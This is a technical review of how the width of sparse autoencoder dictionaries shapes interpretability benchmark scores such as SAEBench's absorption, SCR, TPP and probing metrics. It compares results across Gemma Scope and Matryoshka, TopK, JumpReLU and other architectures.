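TPP applies the same idea to several classes, such as five professions. $A_j$ is the accuracy of the classifier for class $j$, and $A_{i,j}$ is its accuracy after switching off the latents that matter most for class $i$:

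$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \operatorname{mean}_{i=j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}) \;-\; \operatorname{mean}_{i \neq j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

The first term is the intended damage and the second is the side effects. If switching off a class's own latents costs its classifier 0.20 in accuracy and costs the other classifiers 0.03 on average, the score is 0.17. (Karvonen and colleagues print each difference the other way round, which would make a good result negative. The version here agrees with their statement that higher is better.)

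Twenty latents are 0.49% of a 4k dictionary, 0.12% of a 16k one and 0.03% of a 65k one. For this reason, Karvonen and colleagues write in their December 2024 blog post, it is unsurprising that smaller SAEs do better when only a limited number of latents can be switched off.

A smaller share does no harm by itself. If gender has a single latent at both widths, switching off 20 latents is enough at both. The limit matters when the concept is spread over more than 20 latents. If $m$ latents each carry an equal part of it, switching off 20 can remove at most

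$$\min\left(1, \frac{20}{m}\right)$$

of the concept. Suppose that gender occupies 10 latents in a 4k dictionary. If that number grew in proportion to width, it would occupy 160 latents at 65k, and the most that 20 latents could remove would fall from 100% to 12.5%. If it only doubled to 20, the maximum would stay at 100%.

A method that picks the most important latents first captures the least of a concept when the concept is split equally among its latents. If a concept has 100 latents whose contributions fall as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the top 20 carry 69% of it, compared with 20% if the contributions are equal. The penalty for width therefore depends on both how many latents an architecture splits a concept into and how uneven the split is.

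A second effect favours wide dictionaries. For SCR and TPP, Karvonen and colleagues switch off latents and then add the SAE's reconstruction error back, so that nothing else changes. Any part of a concept such as gender that the dictionary failed to capture is in that error, and it remains no matter which latents they switch off. Wider dictionaries usually reconstruct activations more accurately, so they should leave less of the concept in the error.

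Whether the limit of 20 is unfair to wide SAEs depends on the use. Karvonen and colleagues chose it as a practical number for a person to inspect by hand, and that number doesn't grow with the dictionary. For automatic removal, a limit that grows with width would be fairer. The published tests used limits of 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 500 latents, so SAEs can be compared at roughly proportional limits. 5 latents at 4k and 20 at 16k are both 0.12% of the dictionary, and 100 at 65k are 0.15%. Proportional limits would give wide SAEs too large an advantage if the number of latents per concept grows more slowly than the dictionary. Karvonen and colleagues also used the larger limits to test whether the fixed number alone explains the trend with width.

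### Feature absorption

For the absorption score, Karvonen and colleagues train a classifier for each first letter on the language model's activations and use the classifier's direction, $p$, as a stand-in for the true feature. They then choose the main latents by k-sparse probing. The best single latent is always a main latent. They add a second if the pair improves F1 by more than 0.03, and they consider up to ten latents.

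Latent $i$ contributes $c_i = a_i\,(d_i \cdot p)$ to the letter's direction, where $a_i$ is its activation and $d_i$ its decoder direction. A token with activation vector $x$ gets a score above zero only if it meets three conditions:

1. The classifier identifies the first letter correctly.
2. The main latents together contribute less than the full activation vector does, so $\sum_{\text{main}} c_i < x \cdot p$.
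3. Other latents with positive contributions make up at least a chosen share of $x \cdot p$.

The score for that token is then

$$\frac{\sum_{\text{abs}} c_i}{\sum_{\text{abs}} c_i + \sum_{\text{main}} c_i}$$

where "abs" stands for the absorbing latents, the other latents in the third condition. The SAE's absorption score is the average over all test tokens that the classifier gets right. Karvonen and colleagues plot one minus this number, so that higher is better.

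In the published settings, the minimum share is 0, the minimum cosine similarity between an absorbing latent and $p$ is −1, and the maximum number of absorbing latents is the size of the dictionary. These limits exclude nothing, so every latent outside the main set counts if its contribution is positive. The higher maximum is not a large handicap for wide SAEs, because inactive latents contribute zero. At an L0 of 40, only about 40 latents can count on an average token, whether the dictionary has 4,096 latents or 65,536.

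The loose settings let many tiny contributions add up. If the main latent contributes 8 and twelve unrelated latents contribute 0.1 each, the token scores 0.13 even though the main latent works properly. This background should grow with L0, but Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption falls as L0 rises, so the background is probably a small part of the score. The December 2024 version had stricter settings, with a minimum cosine similarity of 0.025 and a minimum share of 0.4, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

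Width has a more direct effect through the choice of main latents. Suppose a letter splits cleanly into $m$ latents, each of which fires on an equal share of its tokens and on nothing else. Using $k$ of them gives an F1 of $2k/(m+k)$, which determines how many become main latents:

| Latents for the letter ($m$) | F1 gained from the second latent | Main latents | Absorption score |
|---|---|---|---|
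| 5 | 0.24 | 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 10 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 10 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.99 |

No absorption occurs in any of these cases, yet the score treats a split into more than ten latents as absorption. First letters rarely split this far. Chanin and colleagues found that one latent, or at most a couple, stood out for each letter in the public Gemma-2-2B SAEs they studied. The ten-latent limit could matter more if someone adapted the score to a broader concept.

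The 0.03 threshold also affects smaller pieces. When the main latents already have perfect precision and 80% recall, another latent must cover about another 5% of the letter's tokens to improve F1 by 0.03. A latent for a single word covers far less, so it counts as absorbing, which is what the score is meant to detect. Chanin and colleagues chose 0.03 after seeing that real splits improved F1 by 0.05 to 0.1, while further latents improved it by less than 0.01. They report that thresholds between 0.01 and 0.05 all work well.

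Their original metric is more conservative. It considers only tokens on which no main latent fires at all, although the classifier finds the letter. For each of these tokens, Chanin and colleagues estimate how much switching off each latent would reduce the language model's preference for the correct letter. They count the token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the classifier's direction and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0. The absorption rate is

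$$\frac{\text{absorbed tokens}}{\text{tokens that the classifier gets right}}$$

Unlike SAEBench's version, this metric shows that the language model uses the absorbing latent. But it misses cases in which the main latent still fires weakly or several latents share the absorbed direction. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the first letter to a later position in the text. If wider dictionaries divide a letter's direction among more latents, fewer tokens will have one latent that leads by 1.0, and the original rate could understate how fast absorption grows. SAEBench's version avoids this problem by adding the latents' contributions together.

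### Automated interpretability

For this score, Karvonen and colleagues sample 1,000 latents that are not dead, whatever the dictionary width. For each latent, a language model uses the description to predict which of 14 test sequences make the latent fire. Ten of the sequences are random, and the other four come from texts on which the latent fires. The score is the share of correct predictions.

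A sample of 1,000 covers about 24% of a 4k dictionary and 1.5% of a 65k one. This does not bias the average, and it hardly affects its precision, which depends mainly on the size of the sample. The difference lies in how often the sampled latents fire. If latent $j$ fires on a share $p_j$ of tokens, L0 is the sum of these shares, so

$$\text{mean firing rate} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} p_j = \frac{L_0}{M}$$

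At an L0 of 160, the average latent fires on 3.9% of tokens in a 4k dictionary and on 0.24% in a 65k one.

Rarer firing can raise or lower a latent's score. A rare latent is almost certainly inactive in all ten random sequences, so predicting that it never fires would be right for 10 of the 14 sequences, or 71%. Latents in wide dictionaries also tend to be more specific, which may make them easier to describe. But a very rare latent provides few texts from which to write or test a description.

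Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) ran into this shortage in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, a study of how reliable such scores are. To get about 250 usable latents, they sampled 300 from a 16k SAE for Pythia-160M but 2,000 from a 65k SAE for Apertus-8B, a larger language model. They attribute the difference to the low mean firing rate of 0.24%. That cannot fully explain it, because a latent with that rate would fire about 780 times in their test corpus of 320,000 tokens. Most latents must have fired much less than the average or failed to reach the study's minimum activation. That minimum also differed between the two language models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of width.

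Excluding dead latents adds a difference between architectures, because the mean firing rate of live latents is L0 divided by their number, not by the stated width. The 65k JumpReLU dictionary has about 14,400 live latents and an L0 of about 20, so its live latents have a mean firing rate of 0.14%. The rate is 0.03% for the 65k TopK dictionary with the same L0. The JumpReLU latents in the sample would therefore fire about four times as often, even at equal width and L0.

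### Percentages of latents that pass a test

Some studies report the percentage of latents that meet a standard. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, count latents whose weights point to a coherent group of words. A latent has to pass three thresholds to count. On average across layers, 24.0% of latents pass for Gemma-2-2B and 25.6% for Gemma-2-9B.

Such percentages can fall with width even while the number of good latents rises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 latents pass in a 4k dictionary and 8,000 pass in a 65k one. The wider dictionary has eight times as many good latents, but the percentage has fallen from 24.4% to 12.2%. In general, if $P$ latents pass in a dictionary of width $M$, and a wider one has $\Delta M$ more latents and $\Delta P$ more that pass, the percentage falls whenever

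$$\frac{\Delta P}{\Delta M} < \frac{P}{M}$$

Here 7,000 of the 61,440 additional latents pass, or 11.4%, below the original 24.4%. A lower pass rate wouldn't be surprising if the additional latents mostly represent rarer features or finer pieces of old ones. Someone who inspects latents at random will care about the percentage, while someone searching for a particular concept may care more about the number that pass.

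The thresholds also have to stay fixed. Liu and Deng set theirs at the median of one layer and apply them to the other layers. Resetting the thresholds this way for every dictionary would mean that half the latents in the chosen layer pass any one test at any width, and much of the effect of width would disappear.

### The remaining scores and the expected directions

Loss Recovered has no limit on the number of latents. It is

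$$\frac{H^{*} - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the language model's normal prediction loss, $H^{*}$ its loss with the SAE's reconstruction, and $H_0$ its loss with the activation set to zero. Width affects this score only through the quality of the reconstruction.

The unlearning test changes 10 or 20 latents, but it forces them to large negative values, so they can have a strong effect even if the knowledge is spread over many latents. It first discards latents that fire too often on ordinary text, with a cut-off of 0.1% or 1%. Latents in a wide dictionary fire less often on average, so a larger share of them is likely to pass the cut-off.

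RAVEL learns which latents to change and doesn't fix how many. The selection covers 16 times as many latents at 65k as at 4k, with the same 7,000 training examples. RAVEL also leaves out the reconstruction error that SCR and TPP add back, so an SAE that reconstructs activations more accurately has a direct advantage.

The table shows which direction each result should move as width grows, judging by the formulas and by how splitting and absorption work.

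| Score | How width enters | Expected direction as width grows |
|---|---|---|
| Loss Recovered | Through reconstruction accuracy only | Better |
| k-sparse probing | More candidates to choose from, but the same $k$ | Either |
| SCR and TPP | The same 20 latents switched off, but less of the concept left in the reconstruction error | Worse if the concept spreads well beyond 20 latents |
| Absorption | More specific latents outside a main set of at most ten | Worse |
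| Automated Interpretability | The 1,000 sampled latents fire less often | Either |
| Unlearning | The same 10 or 20 latents changed, but more latents below the frequency cut-off | Either |
| RAVEL | More latents to choose among with the same training data, but better reconstruction | Either |
| Percentage of latents that pass a test | Width is the denominator | Lower if added latents pass less often than existing ones |

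## Experiments that vary only the width

The simplest way to measure the effect of width is to train SAEs of one architecture on the same layer of the same language model and change only the number of latents. Differences between their scores then can't come from the architecture. Several groups have done this or come close, and the effect they found depends heavily on the score used.

### The Gemma Scope width series

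Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), the predecessor of Gemma Scope 2, describes more than 2,000 JumpReLU SAEs of many widths for the Gemma 2 language models. Training them took over 20% as much compute as training GPT-3, which may help explain why few groups train their own width series.

The release has SAEs of seven widths, doubling from 16k to about a million (1M), for one middle layer of each model (layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B). For two other layers of each model, it has only 16k, 1M and one width in between. Each width comes in several sparsity levels, so researchers can compare wide and narrow SAEs at similar L0.

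Lieberum and colleagues found that wider SAEs reconstruct activations better at a given L0. They also found that most latents fire less often in wider SAEs, though a few still fire extremely often.

Karvonen and colleagues ran SAEBench on SAEs from this release with 16k to 1M latents, at layers 5, 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. The table compares their results with the directions expected from the formulas.

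| Score | Expected direction as width grows | Result for Gemma Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Loss Recovered | Better | Better |
| Automated Interpretability | Either | Better |
| Absorption | Worse | Worse |
| SCR and TPP | Worse if the concept spreads well beyond 20 latents | Worse |
| k-sparse probing | Either | Higher at later layers, with no general width trend named |
| Unlearning | Either | Best at earlier layers, and near zero at the last layer tested whatever the width |

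These trends hold in both language models. Of the same SAEs, the 1M dictionary would be the best choice by Loss Recovered and the 16k one by absorption. The width results appear only in graphs, without numerical values, so the direction of the trends is clearer than their size.

In unlearning tests, the layer can matter more than the width. Every SAE scored close to zero at layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B, so comparing widths or architectures at those layers would show almost no difference.

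The series also does not isolate width completely, because the amount of training data varies. The 16k SAEs were trained on 4 billion tokens, the 1M SAEs on 16 billion and the rest on 8 billion. According to Karvonen and colleagues, absorption increases with training time, so the extra data may account for some of the rise in absorption.

The narrow SAEs' lead on SCR could also come from the fixed limit of 20 latents. In their December 2024 post, Karvonen and colleagues varied this limit for TopK SAEs of several widths at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. With a small limit, narrower SAEs did clearly better at low L0. When they allowed limits of up to 500 latents and counted only each SAE's best result, wider SAEs still had no clear advantage. The small limit may therefore explain part of the narrow SAEs' lead.

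### Absorption at 16k and 65k

Chanin and colleagues measured absorption in Gemma Scope SAEs with their original, conservative metric, which counts a token only if a single latent has taken over representing its first letter. They tested the 16k and 65k SAEs for layers 0 to 17 of Gemma-2-2B, at all available levels of L0. Absorption rates were higher in the wider SAEs and in those with lower L0. The rate varied widely by letter but showed no obvious pattern across layers.

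The two absorption metrics have different weaknesses, so their agreement about width is informative. The original metric could miss absorption in wide dictionaries if several latents share the absorption, but that error would hide an increase with width rather than create a false one.

Greater width and lower L0 are both associated with more absorption, so a comparison that changes both can exaggerate the effect of either. A 65k SAE with an L0 of 20 would probably look much worse than a 16k SAE with an L0 of 150, but only partly because of its width.

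The same study also tested whether width affects how well the latents can be used to change a language model's behaviour. Chanin and colleagues tried to make Gemma-2-2B give the wrong first letter for a word. They switched off the latent for the true letter and set the latent for another, randomly chosen letter to its average strength on words that begin with that letter. They repeated this with 16k and 65k SAEs across layers 0 to 9.

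The edits worked better with the 16k SAEs, and best when L0 was between 75 and 150. This matches the higher F1 scores of the 16k latents as first-letter detectors. For the best SAEs, at layers 7 to 9, the average replacement was substantial, though the edit worked completely on some words and not at all on others. Each edit changes only one latent per letter, so it is likely to fail on any word whose first letter a more specific latent has absorbed. This experiment resembles an SCR test limited to one latent, and it also favours the narrower dictionary.

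### Probing at different layers

Width has a less consistent effect on probing. In the December 2024 post, Karvonen and colleagues report that wider dictionaries are "strictly worse" at layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, but that results at layer 19 are more mixed. They suggest that this difference may reflect how the model processes information, since later layers typically have more abstract features.

One possible explanation is that many of the probing questions concern a whole text, such as its topic or the profession of the person it describes. If the features in an early layer are mostly about individual words, a wider dictionary may have latents for more individual words, and a latent for one word is a poor detector of a profession. A later layer may represent the profession more directly, so the extra latents would do less harm there. Testing this guess would require looking at the latents that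 the probes select at each width.

The layer 5 result also needs some caution. In the March 2025 update to the same post, Karvonen and colleagues say that further evaluations qualitatively changed some of their earlier findings, though they don't list this one among them. In the full paper, they find that k-sparse probing scores fall within a narrow range and so hardly separate widths, architectures or levels of L0. They add that Gao and colleagues, who introduced a similar test in 2024, called their own measure quite noisy even with 61 classification tasks. So wider dictionaries can rank lower throughout a graph even if the differences are small.

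*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports a weaker effect of width. It averages results over 113 classification tasks, all at layer 20 of the language model, and finds width "relatively unimportant to probe success". It also finds that SAEs with a larger L0 give better probes. The main experiments use SAEs with 16k, 131k and 1M latents. The score is AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

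This result is compatible with the one at layer 5 because the two studies use different probes. SAEBench's headline probing score uses one latent, while the probes in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* use 16 or 128. The larger probes lose less when a wider dictionary splits a concept. Together, the results suggest that widening a dictionary affects how many latents a probe needs to detect a concept more than whether the dictionary contains it. The studies also use different layers and tasks, so the number of latents may not fully explain the difference.

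### Feature sensitivity

Most checks on a latent start from texts on which it fires. If all of these texts mention watermelons, the latent seems to represent watermelons, but the texts don't show how many other mentions of watermelons it misses. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) measures a latent's sensitivity, which is how reliably it fires on texts similar to the ones that already activate it.

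The test has four steps:

1. Search 2 million tokens of text for 15 short passages that activate the latent.
2. Show the passages to a language model (GPT-4.1-mini) and ask it for new passages of the same kind.
3. Run 10 of the new passages through the original language model and the SAE.
4. Record the share of the new passages on which the latent fires.

If the latent fires on 8 of the 10 new passages, its sensitivity is 0.8. The test is like measuring recall, except that nobody has to decide in advance which concept the latent represents. Absorption is one cause of low sensitivity.

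A low score could also mean that GPT-4.1-mini wrote unsuitable passages. To check this, Tian and colleagues asked human judges to compare new passages with real activating examples, without telling them where each passage came from. Of 62 generated passages that had failed to activate their latents, the judges rated 79% indistinguishable from the real examples and only one unrelated. They rated 83% of real activating passages indistinguishable. Most of the failures therefore seem to come from the latents.

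Tian and colleagues then applied the test to 29 Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with L0 between 20 and 200. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 at a width of 65k and 0.85 to 0.87 at 1M, so latents in the 1M dictionaries missed about twice as many of the new passages. At a fixed width, SAEs with a higher L0 had slightly higher sensitivity.

Sensitivity fell with width even after Tian and colleagues reweighted the results to give every SAE the same distribution of firing frequencies. The decline was therefore not due only to latents firing less often in wide dictionaries.

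However, these averages exclude any latent with fewer than 15 activating passages in the 2 million tokens, and any latent that stops firing on more than 10% of its examples once they are shortened. These rules removed 51% of the sampled latents at 65k and 79% at 1M, and the share rose with each increase in width. The figure of 0.85 to 0.87 therefore covers only about a fifth of the latents in a 1M dictionary, and these are the more common and probably simpler ones. The decline persisted when Tian and colleagues changed the cut-off for shortened examples, but their method can't measure the sensitivity of the rarest latents.

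They also tested SAEs from SAEBench, choosing those with an L0 closest to 80. Wider SAEs had lower sensitivity in all seven architectures, on both Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. Sensitivity fell even in Matryoshka SAEs, whose nested prefixes should protect general latents as the dictionary grows.

Sensitivity can fall with width while Automated Interpretability improves, because the two tests detect different mistakes. The test for Automated Interpretability includes ten random passages, which rarely contain the latent's concept, so the latent has few chances to miss it. A latent that fires on half of all mentions of watermelons, and on nothing else, could still get an excellent score. In one 1M SAE, Tian and colleagues found 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability. Of these, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. Such latents are a small minority,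 but a user who reads only descriptions and activating examples cannot spot them.

### New latents and refined old ones

Leask and colleagues developed a method to tell whether an extra latent adds information missing from a narrower dictionary or refines what that dictionary already represents. They applied it to eight SAEs they trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, using the same 300 million tokens and sparsity penalty for each and doubling the width each time.

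| Width | L0 | Mean squared error | Loss Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 0.915 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 0.942 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 0.955 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 0.965 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 0.971 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 0.975 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 0.978 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 0.980 |

From 3,072 latents upwards, L0 stays between 42.4 and 43.9, so these six SAEs come close to varying only in width. Across them, the error falls by 40% as the width grows 32-fold. Each doubling reduces the error by less than the one before, from 0.50 for the first to 0.07 for the last.

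To find out what the extra latents do, Leask and colleagues used a technique they call stitching. They took latents from the 1,536-latent SAE and added them to the 768-latent SAE one at a time. If the error fell, the new latent had supplied missing information. If it rose, the stitched SAE was representing the same information twice. The result depended largely on how closely the latent's decoder direction matched anything in the smaller SAE. They therefore count latent $i$ of the larger SAE as novel if

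$$\max_j \cos\left(d_i^{\text{large}},\, d_j^{\text{small}}\right) < 0.7$$

where $j$ runs over every latent in the smaller SAE. They call the remaining latents reconstruction latents, because they rebuild much the same information as latents in the smaller SAE.

By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents are novel, or 43%. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and the closest direction in the smaller SAE has a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. When this latent is active, the error rises by 0.29 in the larger SAE and by 0.59 in the smaller one. The greater rise in the smaller SAE is what you'd expect if it had no latent for the phrase. On average, the other novel latents show a similar pattern.

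The remaining 879 latents, called reconstruction latents, each resemble at least one of the 768 in the smaller SAE. They can replace the latents they resemble, but they can't simply be added. Leask and colleagues moved from 768 latents to 12,288 in four doublings, each time adding the novel latents first and then swapping in the reconstruction latents. Adding the novel latents reduced the error and raised L0. The swaps also reduced the error on average, but they lowered L0 because the larger SAE represents the same information with fewer active latents.

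Some reconstruction latents are finer pieces of a single older latent, as in ordinary feature splitting. Others resemble several older latents, which suggests that the larger SAE has combined them. To investigate this, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the 49,152-latent SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to describe each direction. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people and words that start with a capital E.

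The parts were similar to the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents, so the wide dictionary seems to contain many combinations of concepts that a narrow one represents separately. The meta-SAE explains only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the decomposition is far from complete, but the parts still help identify a latent. Given only descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

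Refined and combined latents should do more than novel ones to lower scores such as SCR, so knowing the proportion of novel latents at widths such as 65k would help explain the SAEBench results. The 43% figure isn't enough to estimate this, because it comes from one doubling of a very small dictionary and depends on the 0.7 threshold. Leask and colleagues also stitched two Gemma Scope SAEs, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, but used a threshold of 0.4, so the shares of novel latents in the two experiments would not be directly comparable.

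### Using a width series to judge an architecture comparison

These experiments show roughly how large a gap mismatched widths can create. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, average sensitivity is about 0.07 higher at 65k than at 1M, so a difference in width could account for all of a 0.07 lead for a new architecture tested at 65k against a JumpReLU baseline at 1M. The same mismatch would unfairly favour the baseline on Loss Recovered and Automated Interpretability, and the new architecture on absorption, SCR, TPP and sensitivity.

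Testing one architecture at several widths can't show whether its ranking against another architecture changes with width. Suppose, with invented numbers, that JumpReLU SAEs have an absorption score of 0.10 at 16k and 0.20 at 65k, where lower is better, and that TopK SAEs score 0.08 at 16k. TopK would still be better at 65k if its score doubled to 0.16, but worse if it tripled to 0.24. The JumpReLU scores are the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires training and testing both architectures at both widths. Tian and colleagues tested seven architectures at several widths, but their results were too noisy to support strong claims about differences between the architectures.

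## Experiments that vary architecture and width together

SAEBench is the most complete public experiment that trains several architectures at several widths. It shows that width changes how far some architectures lead others, most clearly for Matryoshka SAEs. There is much less evidence that width changes which of two architectures scores higher.

### The SAEBench grid

Karvonen and colleagues trained an SAE for every combination of the suite's seven architectures, three widths and six target levels of L0 (20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640). They did this for both layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M, which gave 252 SAEs in total.

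All the SAEs were trained on the same data from the Pile, a large public collection of text, with the same batch size and learning rate. A difference between two SAEs at a given width and L0 is therefore due to architecture, chance or both. Chance matters because the grid has only one SAE for each combination.

L0 is the least controlled part of the design. The designer sets it directly in TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, but the other four architectures control it only indirectly, through a sparsity penalty, so their L0 can miss the target.

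This affects how to read the best-known graph of the results, which averages each architecture's scores over all its SAEs with an L0 between 40 and 200. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the graph is mainly for seeing how scores change with width, not for ranking architectures. Suppose a score rises by 0.001 for each additional active latent, whatever the architecture. SAEs with L0s of 40, 80 and 160 have an average L0 of 93, while SAEs with L0s of 60, 120 and 190 have an average L0 of 123. The second group's average score would be 0.03 higher, even though both groups would score the same at any given L0.

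The same problem can distort the trend for a single architecture if its L0 differs between widths. A second graph avoids this by showing the change from 16k to 65k separately at each L0, though it makes the architectures harder to compare.

### Changes from 4k to 65k

The table summarises the results for Gemma-2-2B. Karvonen and colleagues describe the trend for each of the first four scores. For k-sparse probing, TPP and RAVEL, they say only that most architectures get worse at detecting and separating concepts as width increases.

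| Score | Change from 4k to 65k | Best at 65k, at commonly used L0 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss Recovered | Generally better in every architecture | BatchTopK, then TopK |
| Automated Interpretability | Generally better in every architecture | Matryoshka and BatchTopK among the best |
| Absorption | Worse in six architectures, only slightly worse in Matryoshka | Matryoshka |
| SCR | Worse in most architectures, generally better in Matryoshka | Matryoshka |
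| k-sparse probing, TPP and RAVEL | Worse in most architectures, taken as a group | Matryoshka |
| Unlearning | No trend named | No winner named |

On the first two scores, mismatched widths favour the wider SAE regardless of architecture. On absorption and SCR, the size of the bias depends on the architecture. A TopK SAE can score much worse when it is wider, while a Matryoshka SAE scores only slightly worse or no worse.

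At a width of 65k, the ranking by Loss Recovered also depends on L0. Below an L0 of 100, BatchTopK comes first, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-anneal and ReLU. Between 100 and 500, most of these gaps nearly close, and only P-anneal and ReLU remain clearly behind. Two of the top five could easily swap places in this L0 range at another width, but the swap would hardly matter to a user.

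Small gaps are common on the other scores too. In their March 2025 update, Karvonen and colleagues say that TopK, BatchTopK, P-anneal, Gated and JumpReLU are often difficult to tell apart on SAEBench. Their order may well vary from width to width, but some of that variation would be noise. A reversal would be more informative if it involved Matryoshka or ReLU, the two architectures that stand out most.

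At a width of 65k, ReLU SAEs do worst of the seven architectures on Loss Recovered, absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP. The exception is probing with a single latent, where 65k ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 have the best scores.

Karvonen and colleagues report that lead only for 65k dictionaries. It may not carry over to narrower ones, because an L0 of 200 is 0.3% of the latents at 65k but almost 5% at 4k. Probing scores are also close together, so a small change could remove the lead. For now, it is safest to treat the lead as a result about 65k dictionaries with unusually high L0.

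### How far Matryoshka's lead depends on width

Karvonen and colleagues count Matryoshka as the best architecture on five of the eight scores at 65k: absorption, SCR, TPP, RAVEL and k-sparse probing. The probing result is less certain than the others, since their update calls Matryoshka only "near best" there. Both descriptions can be right, because Bussmann and colleagues found that Matryoshka has the best probing scores at low L0 and beats BatchTopK at every L0, but that other architectures catch up at higher L0. Above an L0 of 200, Matryoshka often loses its lead on the other scores too.

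Where Matryoshka leads, the margin can be very large. Bussmann and colleagues compare Matryoshka with BatchTopK, which uses the same activation rule but doesn't train nested prefixes. The figures below are for 65k SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with an L0 of 40.

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Average number of latents per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained by the reconstruction | 70% | 72% |

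Matryoshka almost eliminates absorption, but it lowers reconstruction accuracy by two percentage points, and training with five nested prefixes takes about 50% longer. Someone who wants to find a concept in a single latent would probably accept both drawbacks.

Bussmann and colleagues repeated the comparison at widths of 4k, 16k and 65k, averaging over L0 levels of 40, 80 and 160. As width increased, Matryoshka improved or stayed stable on almost all scores, while the other architectures often got worse. Matryoshka's average is easy to compare with those for TopK and BatchTopK because all three reach these L0 levels by design.

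Bussmann and colleagues took their baseline SAEs from SAEBench, trained their own on the same data in the same order, and used the same tests. Karvonen is also an author of both papers. The two papers are therefore best treated as two analyses of nearly the same experiment, and the second doesn't independently confirm the SAEBench results.

The experiment shows that Matryoshka's advantage grows with width, but accounts differ on how much of it remains at smaller widths. The SAEBench paper reports similar trends at smaller widths, with clearer differences at larger ones. The update says that the improvements "may be diminished or non-existent at smaller scales". Neither reports that Matryoshka falls behind at smaller widths on a score it wins at 65k. Together, they suggest that its lead may disappear on some scores as the dictionary gets narrower.

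The theory of absorption and hedging suggests a shrinking lead, but the severity of the hedging depends on the prefix sizes. The first prefix of the 65k SAE has 2,048 latents, or 1/32 of the dictionary. The same fraction of a 4k SAE would be only 128 latents, which would probably mix many features together. Keeping the first prefix at 2,048 latents would instead make it half of the 4k dictionary. These two designs for a narrow Matryoshka SAE could rank differently against BatchTopK.

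### Is the decline in SCR only a matter of the limit?

SCR normally switches off 20 latents, which is a smaller share of a wider dictionary. If this alone explained why most architectures score worse on SCR as width increases, Matryoshka's growing lead would partly reflect the arbitrary choice of 20. Karvonen and colleagues checked whether it did by comparing 16k and 65k SAEs with 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 500 latents switched off.

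If the limit fully explained the wider SAE's disadvantage, the disadvantage should disappear once the limit covers every latent that carries the concept. Karvonen and colleagues report that it persists for architectures without nested prefixes, and suggest splitting or absorption as the cause. Latents that combine concepts could produce this effect. If a wide dictionary has a latent for female nurses, switching it off removes information about both gender and the profession that the classifier is supposed to identify. Raising the limit doesn't solve that problem and may make it worse.

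The paper's discussion and figure caption are inconsistent about ReLU. According to the discussion, all architectures without a hierarchy get worse from 16k to 65k, which would include ReLU. But according to the caption, ReLU and Matryoshka both improve. The caption is probably more accurate, because it describes the plotted results and names ReLU specifically. It is also consistent with the paper's statement that SCR falls with width for "most" architectures.

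The update says that SCR got worse with width for all the architectures tested before Matryoshka, but those results came from an earlier set of SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues have since changed how they train ReLU SAEs, which may explain why ReLU now improves with width. The change also overturned their earlier finding that ReLU had little absorption.

The check is also hard to interpret at a limit of 500. At a width of 65k, the differences between architectures are consistent for limits from 5 to 50, but not at 500. The ranking at the standard limit of 20 is therefore fairly robust for someone who inspects latents by hand, but it may not apply to large automatic edits.

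Second, the check keeps the number of latents equal, not their share of the dictionary. A wide SAE could do worse than a narrow one whenever both use the same number of latents and still do better when both use the same share, for example with 20 latents at 65k against 5 at 16k.

### Which reversals the results rule out

Karvonen and colleagues publish separate graphs of the scores at each width and an online browser for comparing individual SAEs. In their written accounts, they don't name any pair of architectures whose ranking reverses between widths. The trends they describe rule out some reversals but not others.

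Take ReLU's SCR score on Gemma-2-2B. ReLU has the lowest score at 65k, although it improved from 16k. Let $R$ be its score and $A$ the score of any architecture that got worse over the same range. Then, at the same L0 and limit,

$$R_{16\text{k}} < R_{65\text{k}} < A_{65\text{k}} < A_{16\text{k}}$$

ReLU must therefore have been behind at 16k too, and by more. Width changes the margin here, but not the order.

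The same reasoning doesn't settle the order for Matryoshka. If $M$ is its SCR score, the reported trends say that

$$M_{65\text{k}} > A_{65\text{k}}, \qquad M_{65\text{k}} > M_{16\text{k}}, \qquad A_{16\text{k}} > A_{65\text{k}}$$

Matryoshka's lead must have been smaller at 16k, but it could have been positive, zero or negative. Only the scores can show which, and the gap may be too small to measure reliably with one SAE per combination.

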